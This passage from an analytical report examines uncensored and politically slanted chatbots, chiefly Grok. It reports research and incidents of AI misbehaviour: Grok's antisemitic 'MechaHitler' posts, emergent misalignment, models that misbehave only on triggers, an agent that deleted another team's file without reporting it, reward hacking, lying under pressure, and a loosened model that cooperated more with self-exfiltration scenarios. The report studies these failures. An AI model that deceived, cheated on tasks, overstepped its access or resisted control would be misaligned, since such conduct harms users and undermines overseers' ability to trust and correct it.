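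The argument is strongest when the restrictions come from an authoritarian government. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. The original often refused to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, or repeated the official position. Perplexity retrained it to answer them factually. This kind of uncensoring is easy to defend because an accurate answer about Tiananmen endangers nobody.

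But R1 1776 is a poor precedent for removing refusals in general. Perplexity targeted particular political subjects, which does not require making a model willing to help with malware. Removing refusals might not even have been enough, because a model can answer every question and still give the Chinese government's version of events. This matters to buyers of other altered models, since 38% of the uncensored repositories that Garcia and colleagues counted were based on Chinese models.

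### Looseness or privacy?

Venice has sold privacy and fewer restrictions together since its launch. The full title of Unchained's podcast episode about the launch, *Erik Voorhees' New Venture*, includes the claim that AI needs "Privacy and Uncensorability". Venice says it does not store prompts on its own systems, and it sends users' requests through an outside relay to hide their identities. Customers who choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model get this anonymity but still face the developer's refusals, so for them Venice is mainly a privacy service.

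Unbottled's *Uncensored AI Chat*, from a much smaller seller, uses a similar pitch: "No refusals. No one reads your chats." Only 15 of its 128 models (12%) are uncensored, but those 15 could account for most of its use. Venice's catalogue doesn't show which models customers use either, and its revenue would show what they want only if the company reported income from uncensored models separately.

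Privacy and the lack of refusals also make each other more valuable. Someone who writes erotica or asks about an illness has more reason than most to avoid leaving a record, and a privacy service that refused such requests would lose some of its appeal. Privacy can be a good reason to choose a seller even for someone whose requests are never refused. But it also removes a safeguard, because a company that keeps no conversations has little evidence to give investigators after a crime. Abliteration doesn't store prompts or replies for ordinary access, and it doesn't check identities, so it may know very little about a customer who misuses its model.

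These firms are still tiny compared with the mainstream market. Venice has 3 million users, while Grok's features had 117 million monthly users in March 2026 and ChatGPT had reached around a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025. In early 2026, SpaceX's AI division took in about as much every eight days as Venice would earn in a year at its annualised rate. Free downloads make the uncensored market larger than these sales suggest, but nobody knows by how much, because makers receive no usage data from models that people run on their own computers.

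Voorhees wants Venice to serve "at least a few hundred million people", about a hundred times its present number. The theory of niche products suggests that a company with this ambition will move towards the middle of the market, since most people rarely have a request refused. Venice can already offer them another reason to switch, because it sells the same OpenAI and Anthropic models they use elsewhere and promises anonymity.

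## Does political contrarianism sell?

Political slant sold newspapers long before companies tried to use it to sell chatbots. In 1870, almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Andrew Hall of Stanford University. Neutral reporting became a selling point in the twentieth century, and cable television and the internet later brought partisan news back. Economists have two main explanations for slanted news, which differ on whether competition reduces it.

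### Why news companies slant towards their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) assumes that people enjoy news that fits their beliefs, and that a newspaper can cater to this taste without lying by choosing which true details to print. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote a gloomy economist, while another can call it a rise of just 0.2 points and quote a cheerful one.

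Readers in this model also dislike blatant distortion, so a paper reports a compromise:

reported news = (1 − w) × the facts + w × the belief it caters to.

The weight w is larger the more readers value confirmation relative to accuracy. If all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers slant the news exactly as much as a monopoly would, but charge less.

If readers disagree, competition makes each newspaper more slanted. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the facts are at 0, and a paper's report falls halfway between the facts and the beliefs it caters to. A monopoly caters to the average reader and reports 0. Two competing papers cater to beliefs at −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's, and report −0.75 and 0.75. They move this far apart to avoid competing as hard on price, as in the revised version of Hotelling's model. If the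 left-wing paper catered to −1 instead, it would win 54% of readers rather than half, but its price would fall by about 10% and its profit by about 2%. Anyone who read both papers could recover all the facts, because each prints what the other leaves out.

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) explain how news can be slanted even if nobody wants slant. Readers in their model want only the truth but cannot easily tell which newspapers are reliable, so they trust a newspaper less when it contradicts what they believe. For example, suppose a reader is 70% sure that a policy has failed, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or right only 80% of the time. A report of failure should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the newspaper is always right from 50% to 53%, while a report of success should lower it to 44%. A newspaper with surprising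 but accurate news therefore has a reason to withhold it.

In this model, slant shrinks when readers soon learn the truth, as they do with weather forecasts. Competition can also reduce slant, because a rival's report may expose a distortion. The two models therefore predict opposite effects when a new company enters the market.

Newspapers seem to respond to their customers. *What Drives Media Slant?* found that readers' preferences explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant among American dailies, and that the owner's identity explained far less. The owner could matter more at xAI, since Musk has publicly complained about Grok's answers and few newspaper owners do the same about individual articles.

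### What is different about chatbots

A company can slant a chatbot more easily than an editor can slant a newspaper, since one line in a system prompt affects every conversation. But chatbots only partly meet several other conditions in these models of media slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers become extreme to protect their prices, whereas most people use chatbots for free. Politics is also a small part of what people ask about, and someone who mostly wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to choose a chatbot by its views on immigration. Even on X, where political arguments are common, requests to check facts made up 7.6% of interactions with the Grok and Perplexity accounts, according to *@Grok Is This True?*.

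Gentzkow and Shapiro's account probably fits chatbots better. Users can see whether code runs, but they rarely find out whether an answer about tax policy was right, so they may well judge it by whether it sounds plausible. They can check the answer with a second chatbot for free, which should discourage distortion, but only if they do it.

The biggest difference between a newspaper and a chatbot is that a chatbot can give each user a different answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which each revealed before asking the same question. OpenAI's GPT consistently adapted its answers to the user, while Google's open-weight model Gemma almost always refused to take a position. A company whose model adapts like GPT can please both sides with one product, which leaves less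 room for a chatbot that caters to only one of them.

### Chatbots with a political brand

In April 2023, Musk said he would build an alternative to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He released it as Grok that November and has since described his aim as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. The phrase is about accuracy rather than conservatism, but Musk has long contrasted such AI with what he calls "woke" AI, so conservatives had good reason to think the product was meant for them.

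Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has a chatbot called Arya. Trump Media, which owns President Trump's network Truth Social, began testing an AI search tool in August 2025, using technology from Perplexity. Neither has reliable public usage figures. Grok's figures are much more reliable, but they cannot show how many people came for its politics, and its largest surge in downloads coincided with a craze for sexualised images.

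No openly left-wing chatbot has become as well known. This may be because liberals have less to complain about, since Americans of both parties tend to see mainstream models as leaning left. If those models already cater to liberals, a new company has more to gain by appealing to conservatives.

### How Americans see the mainstream models

The main evidence for that lean comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and showed people pairs of answers without naming the models. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On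 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

These are perceptions, and a true statement can look slanted to someone who dislikes it. The researchers tried to limit this problem by asking about values questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. The finding is also more credible because many Democrats saw the lean, and they had no obvious partisan reason to complain about it.

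Slant doesn't seem to have much effect on market share. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot even though people rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted. Gemini has gained a lot of market share since then, but its neutrality is only one possible reason.

### Where Grok stands

Researchers have measured Grok's politics many times and reached conflicting results. In 2024, David Rozado gave 24 models eleven political quizzes, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI, rated models' answers on a seven-point scale in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their survey in late summer 2025. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged 1,600 responses to Reddit users' questions, and a model counted as neutral if liberals and conservatives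 approved of its answers equally. The Washington Post tested leading chatbots in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Rozado's quizzes, 2024 | Left of centre, like most models |
| Promptfoo's test of Grok 4 | Left of centre, but to the right of most rivals |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, late summer 2025 | The most left-slanted of the major models |
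| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026 | The only model without an overall liberal lean |
| Washington Post, 2026 | Leaned left more often than not |

Results differ partly because the tests covered different versions of Grok, whose instructions xAI has repeatedly changed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably. Results also depend on the test method. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that a popular political quiz exaggerates the lean of some models and that rewording the questions changes the results significantly.

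Grok may also be hard to place because it takes strong positions in both directions. Promptfoo found that it was the model most likely to take extreme positions and to disagree when the others agreed. In the 2026 approval study, it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. A model like this can score near the centre on average while giving few neutral answers. At least in these tests, "contrarian" describes Grok more accurately than "conservative" does.

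The results from Sweden are clearer. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions of six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election campaign, using a scale from −2 to 2. Grok's ranking of the propositions differed most from the other models'. It was more supportive of immediately deporting immigrants for minor offences (1.43, against an average of 0.63 for the others) and of life sentences for teenagers (1.07 against 0.36). It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the others supported on average (0.83). The other models were already on the tougher side of the scale on crime and immigration, so Grok was not balancing a left-wing consensus on those issues.

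Even neutrality rankings depend on the test. In the Post's investigation, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases. But Vetto, a company that publishes its own benchmark, ranked the same model last of five, with a pass rate of 30%, after conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 came first with 72%. A balanced first answer evidently does not guarantee balance throughout a long conversation. Any of these companies could therefore find a test to support its advertising.

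### Do people choose the partisan model?

People tend to choose models that match their politics, but the effect is moderate. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one, even though the later task paid people for accurate answers.

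Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier. Törnberg and colleagues' simulation figures imply a rate of about 77% when brand names were visible and 65% when they were hidden. Brands therefore seem to add some loyalty, but most of it remained when the names were hidden.

A political brand increases sales only if it attracts more people than it puts off, or if those it attracts will pay more. A partisan gap in a model's use does not mean that the model has more users overall. If the parties are the same size, a model chosen by 35% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats has the same overall share as one chosen by 25% of each.

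In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered people a more openly partisan choice, between two fact-checking chatbots they had built from the same OpenAI model. One relied mainly on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News, and each was also told to reflect that side's principles. In their second study, 293 Americans saw the lists of outlets and then chose a bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

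More than a third of conservatives therefore turned down the bot designed for them. Some may have distrusted its sources, which included Breitbart and Newsmax. There was no neutral bot, so the study can't show how many people would have preferred one. The right-wing bot was also slightly less accurate, but participants couldn't have known this when they chose.

People seem to prefer neutral answers when they rate them one at a time. Hall reports that Democrats and Republicans in the slant surveys each rated answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party did. But both groups, and independents, gave their highest ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. This is the best evidence against partisan chatbots as a mass product, though some people may have called an answer unslanted because they agreed with it. Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, published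 by Free Systems, also cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their views, even though these left them less informed. People may sincerely value neutrality and still enjoy agreement more in the moment.

On X, people's choice of AI fact-checker also differs by party. *@Grok Is This True?* examined about 1.67 million fact-check requests made between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity's account. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, telling people that a fact-check came from Grok split their reactions by party, while naming Perplexity did not. Grok's brand therefore makes its correct answers less convincing to some of the people who see them.

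There is little evidence that many conservatives avoid AI because of its politics. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently, according to *The Politics of AI*, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education. A right-wing chatbot must therefore win most of its customers from chatbots they already use.

### The government as a buyer

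A government can reward a political position that few consumers would pay for. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to federal purchases, but few large developers want to lose the government as a customer.

Officials published detailed guidance that December. According to Hall, it bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore argue for one side when a user asks it to. The wording also appears to allow a partisan mode if the company clearly labels it.

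As written, the order rewards neutrality rather than contrarianism, since a chatbot with a hidden conservative slant would break the rule as clearly as one with a hidden liberal slant. But the administration that issued it complains about "woke" AI, so a company might reasonably expect officials to look harder for liberal slant than for conservative slant. Brookings warned that pressure to make chatbots more conservative "to curry favor with administration officials" would undermine trust in them.

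So far there is little evidence that Grok's politics earned it special treatment. Three of xAI's rivals received similar defence contracts at around the same time. xAI's later purchasing deal charges 42 cents per agency, so it would bring in only $210 even if 500 agencies signed up. The deal may still be valuable if agencies get used to Grok and pay a normal price later, but rivals can hope for the same.

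The order does not seem to have shifted the mainstream models much either. According to The Decoder, the Post's 2026 tests found that most still leaned left, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 giving the most skewed answers. The threat of losing federal contracts may mainly have made companies talk more about neutrality.

### Neutrality as a selling point

The large developers have mostly responded to accusations of bias by promising balance. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted its own to handle both sides of a contentious issue. It also compared Llama 4's political lean with that of Musk's Grok, which suggests Grok had become a reference point for companies that wanted to look less liberal. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) likewise treats the two models' lean as comparable.

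Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests for political bias in their own models. Both companies wrote political questions, ran them through their models and had AI systems score the answers. OpenAI defined five kinds of bias. Anthropic set a goal of "even-handedness" and released its test for others to use. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 also covered how often the model refused political requests and how well it presented opposing views.

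Hall calls these tests serious but objects that the companies used their own models as judges. A politically slanted model may not detect its own slant, and his research with Westwood and Grimmer found that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Independent raters would be more convincing, though they would cost more and still disagree among themselves.

Neutrality is probably the better strategy for a company with many users. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The study measured only stated interest, but a company can get this result by changing its models' instructions, without offending existing customers. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a monopoly stays in the middle for a similar reason.

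A chatbot can also be too balanced. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that each person should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the answer. A chatbot that treats every question as open can be as unhelpful as a partisan one, and mistakes like this make "truth-seeking" an attractive slogan.

### Correcting a lean or selling a new one

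Grok's defenders can argue that it corrects a real lean. Americans of both parties saw most models as left-leaning, and a market in which every major product leans the same way serves some people badly. Competition is supposed to encourage new companies to offer something different in such a market. Grok may also have pushed Meta and others to take the problem seriously.

Critics can reply that xAI has replaced one lean with another. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research that found Grok tended towards conservative nationalism and Gemini towards progressive values. xAI also added its "politically incorrect" instruction in July 2025 after Musk complained about Grok's answers, not after a published measurement of bias.

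One way to tell whether a model has gone beyond correction is to see whether it treats both sides alike. In the audit with scripted users, Grok adapted its answers to suit conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones. A model that had only been corrected would not treat the two groups differently. Together with the Swedish results, this suggests that some recent versions of Grok have gone beyond correction on at least some issues. But the American tests are too inconsistent to show that Grok is conservative overall.

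Variety could still be useful even if every model is slanted, because people could compare them, like the reader who buys both newspapers. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado is more worried that politically diverse AI systems could deepen polarisation. People return to the same model at a high rate, which supports this concern, since someone who asks only one chatbot gets its slant without other models' answers to correct it.

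The models could also drift further apart without anyone intending it. Törnberg and colleagues trained copies of three open-weight models on simulated feedback from audiences that were either 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. Real audiences are much less divided, so the experiment shows what could happen but doesn't measure how fast it is happening. In a smaller test, giving both copies feedback from the whole population cut the difference from 32% to 4%. Competing companies could get a similar effect by sharing feedback, but each has a commercial reason to keep its data to itself.

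## Does loosening tone and content weaken other safeguards?

xAI wanted to change Grok's slant in July 2025 when it told the chatbot not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. A ruder tone costs a company little by itself, but it would cost much more if it also weakened limits that the company wanted to keep.

### The instructions behind "MechaHitler"

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted a series of antisemitic replies. It praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and called itself "MechaHitler", according to eWeek. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation into insults against President Erdoğan and his late mother, and a court restricted access to Grok's posts.

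xAI traced the replies to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, which means until about 3 pm the next day. Dataconomy (2025) quotes two of them: "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post".

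Telling Grok to reflect the tone of a post and not be afraid to offend would be harmless under a post about gardening. Under a neo-Nazi's post, the first instruction made Grok likely to sound like a neo-Nazi and the second made it less likely to hold back, though neither mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI also required such claims to be well substantiated, but this did little to prevent jokes and suggestive rhymes, which don't make claims that anyone could check.

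Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so people could get hateful replies by writing hateful posts. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had the same weakness in 2016, when users baited it into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

xAI suspended the account's replies, deleted the old instructions, reorganised the code around them and published the new system prompt. On 12 July, however, Musk put some of the blame on training. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both explanations can be right. Grok had learned to imitate extremists from its training text, as any model trained on much of the internet would, and the instructions made it more likely to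 do so.

The episode also affected the next model, Grok 4. It had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) found that xAI had added a line telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

This is strong evidence that instructions about tone and slant can undo a limit on hate speech. It is much weaker evidence about help with dangerous tasks, because xAI's explanation concerned hateful replies. xAI could remove the fault within a day, whereas changes made through training are harder to reverse.

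### When narrow training changes the whole model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a typical experiment, they fine-tune a well-behaved model on code with security holes and compare how often it gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code before and after the fine-tuning.

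Training data other than code can also produce the effect. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, produced it with six kinds of training data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Starting with a better-behaved model does not seem to prevent it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training used different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

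One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and post-training then teaches it to act as a helpful assistant. Writing insecure code without being asked fits a villain better than a competent assistant. Fine-tuning on such code may therefore move the model towards what *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls "dark character archetypes (malicious, subversive, sarcastic)". Sarcasm is also part of what xAI sells. The paper proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

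Researchers have found support for this explanation in features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a recognisable idea. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people invent to get past refusals. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model returned its behavior almost to normal.

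This gives companies a reason to worry about edgy personas, but none of these experiments trained a model to be edgy and then measured its other safeguards. Becoming misaligned may make a model more sarcastic, but that doesn't show that sarcasm causes misalignment. The 62% is the highest rate for any single feature, and the rate for sarcasm may be lower. The training examples were also harmful in themselves. A rude joke that a user has asked for hurts nobody, so a model might learn to tell one without learning to be malicious.

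The form of the training material seems to matter too. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial pairs of requests and replies with the same content did. If this holds for edgy material, a company takes a bigger risk by training its model on crude replies than on crude forum posts. But training on replies is the more direct way to give a chatbot a persona.

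Political slant may carry a separate risk. *Knowingly Wrong* found that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment. This would matter to a company that trained its model to assert a contrarian claim the model otherwise treated as false. The finding is less obviously relevant to questions of value.

### Why a company might miss the damage

A developer could try to loosen one limit and test whether the others still hold, but a short test can easily miss emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this misalignment is uneven. A model may answer some questions harmfully and others well.

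Asking a model about itself is not much help in detecting harmful behavior. Weckauff and colleagues trained models that gave harmful answers, and while some of these described themselves as misaligned, others identified as aligned AI systems.

Offering separate modes makes testing harder still. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only in response to particular words or circumstances. Mixing in ordinary training data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the misbehaviour from general tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the original training material. A company that trained a model for an unhinged mode could therefore miss a problem in that mode if it tested only the default one.

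This also casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding that a small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data reversed the misalignment. Both findings could be correct for different models and tests, but a developer should repeat its checks in every mode before concluding that such a fix has worked.

Checking the training data first may take less work. *Knowingly Wrong* describes research on "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil. Researchers can measure how far a set of training examples would push a model in one of these directions and flag suspicious sets before using them. xAI could in principle do this with the sexually explicit conversations it used to train Grok.

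### Models trained to refuse less

Anthropic has tested something closer to what "uncensored" sellers offer. It trains a version of each of its main models that refuses less often, to find out what the model could do if misused. It ran automated behaviour tests on such a version of Claude Opus 4.6.

This version refused almost nothing, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods and the handling of model parameters. It seldom refused even when its system prompt told it to. Written instructions may therefore not be enough to keep a few limits on a loosened model, and anyone who wants to sell one with such limits may need separate filters.

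The side effects on character were fairly small. Anthropic found mild to moderate declines in many character traits, slightly more invented information, and modest increases in measures of deception and self-preservation, all within the range of its other recent models. There was a larger change in how the model responded to system prompts describing it as having already copied itself out of the company's control, with which it cooperated significantly more. It was also much more permissive when grading other models' responses to harmful requests.

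In its second test, Anthropic studied Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work. Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often, in some cases with kinds of request Anthropic had not meant to allow, but its levels of deception and sabotage hardly changed.

In these two models, training that reduced refusals affected refusals of related requests much more than it affected honesty. This is reassuring about the most alarming version of emergent misalignment, but not about misuse. Anthropic tested its own models, which it had already trained carefully, and neither had an edgy persona. A small company altering someone else's model might get worse results.

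### What xAI's own tests found

xAI has changed Grok's conversational style and published some safety results before and after. The company described Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, as having "more natural, fluid dialogue". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) give the following rates, where lower is better.

| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
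|---|---|---|---|
| Lying when under pressure to lie | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Changing an answer after the user suggests a wrong one | 7% | 19–23% | 4% |
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperating when the system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on all four measures. Most strikingly, it gave in to users' mistakes about three times as often. Rewarding pleasant conversation could plausibly cause this, since people enjoy agreement. But xAI did not attribute the increase to the new style, and it also changed other parts of the training.

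Five months later, Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on the first three measures. xAI had kept its permissive brand, so even if the new style caused the earlier problems, the company could apparently fix them. The comparison is imperfect because xAI modified the lying test for Grok 4.20.

xAI attributed the increase in the last row to Grok 4.20 following system prompts better. A company that sells modes wants this obedience, but a model that reliably becomes rude when instructed to may also reliably become harmful when a developer instructs it to.

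Grok 4.20 was also more willing than Grok 4.1 to carry out harmful tasks as an agent, a system that uses software tools. In a test of openly malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.1 complied in 4% or 14% of cases, depending on the version, and Grok 4.20 in 30%. Yet Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful chat request in xAI's ordinary refusal test. A company can evidently strengthen one safeguard while unintentionally weakening another.

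### Adult content in Kids Mode

A company can also loosen a model for some users and keep it strict for others. Grok's Kids Mode relied on this separation, but Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the separation often failed. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, Common Sense Media's testers used accounts with ages set from 13 to 17. They tested Grok's app, its website and its account on X, on free and paid plans, and avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers would not know.

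The app gave users who said they were under 18 only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Adults also got Bad Rudi, who talked about objectionable behaviour. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions and taking part in erotic role-play, even with Kids Mode on.

The changed voices suggest that the software sometimes switched to the wrong character, which would be a different fault from a model's safeguards gradually weakening, but Common Sense Media did not establish the cause. Either way, xAI created the risk by putting erotic characters in the same app as a children's companion. If a company offered no erotic characters, its model could still produce sexual content, but a child could not reach an adult companion by accident.

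Other failures did not involve companions. With Kids Mode on, Grok made sexualised images, told a supposed 14-year-old a cruel joke about obese people and described sexual assault as "regret sex". Common Sense Media thought Grok treated ambiguous prompts as a chance to be clever or edgy. This is consistent with the idea that a persona can affect answers where nobody wanted it, but weak age protections could produce similar failures in a polite model.

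The separation had some effect. Grok's app rejected debunked conspiracy theories more firmly than its X account did, and the X account repeated stereotypes and mimicked accents more often. So xAI was able to make one setting stricter than another, but the stricter setting still wasn't strict enough for children.

Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that "Kids Mode doesn't work" and that Grok was among the worst chatbots the organisation had assessed (Common Sense Media, 2026). The assessment mostly gives examples rather than failure rates, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between Grok and its rivals comes from Grok's edgy modes.

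### Do edgy models cheat more?

If loosening a model's tone damaged its character generally, edgy models might also behave worse in tasks where tone is irrelevant. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers a rough check. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score without doing the job properly. The test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated.

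In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for models not on the tracker's front page.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
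| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Something other than marketing must be able to cause very large differences in results. Grok came second to last, which is consistent with a link between edgy marketing and weaker safeguards, but one of Google's models did worse, and Google does not market Gemini as edgy. The two Google models were 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the 50.1 points between Grok and the best model.

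Grok's position could also be due to chance. If edginess were unrelated to cheating, any given model would still have a one in ten chance of finishing in the bottom two of 20. Gray Swan's estimates are uncertain too. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The most likely cause of cheating is the way developers train agents. They reward a model for completing tasks, and if the scoring has loopholes, the model can learn to exploit them. A polite model can learn this as easily as a rude one. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This resembles emergent misalignment, but it starts with cheating rather than an edgy tone.

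Gemini's poor result doesn't rule out a link, though, because a persona could be one of several causes of cheating. Grok 4.7 might have cheated less if its developer had trained it to be polite. The persona and the cheating could also share a cause. A company that spends little on safety may find it cheaper to sell a permissive model and may also do less to prevent cheating. xAI's small safety team in 2025 makes this plausible, but doesn't prove it for a model released a year later.

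SpaceX could learn much more by running Grok through the same scenarios twice, once with its ordinary instructions and once in an edgy mode. This would test the effect of instructions. To test the effect of training, it would have to train two copies of the same model, one to be edgy and the other to be polite, and keep everything else the same.

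## What does the positioning cost in law, distribution and reputation?

When a model's safeguards fail, its developer loses money only if someone acts on the failure. For Grok's developer, that could be a regulator, court, app store, advertiser, business customer or departing employee. Most of the official action concerns the sexualised images that Grok posted on X in December 2025 and January 2026.

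### Investigations and lawsuits

| Who is acting | Subject | What it could cost | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | X's duty to protect users from illegal content | Up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open, with no findings by 14 October 2026 |
| European Commission | Risks created by Grok on X | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Open in December 2026 |
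| Prosecutors in Paris | The images and other matters | Criminal penalties | Open in April 2026 |
| People suing in the United States | Sexualised images, including images of children | Damages of unknown size | In progress in May 2026 |

Ofcom has published the most about the progress of its investigation. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom opened the case on 12 January, four days after X limited image requests to paying users. Britain's Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly once X is aware of it. Ofcom set out to establish whether X had met these duties for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and whether it had kept children away from pornography.

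In October Ofcom set aside the questions about children and pornography without making a finding. It had discovered that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography, but the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom is still gathering evidence on illegal content. If the evidence is strong enough, it will send X a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before it decides, so a fine is unlikely before 2027. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. Such an order could cost X more than a fine, because its business depends on subscriptions and adverts.

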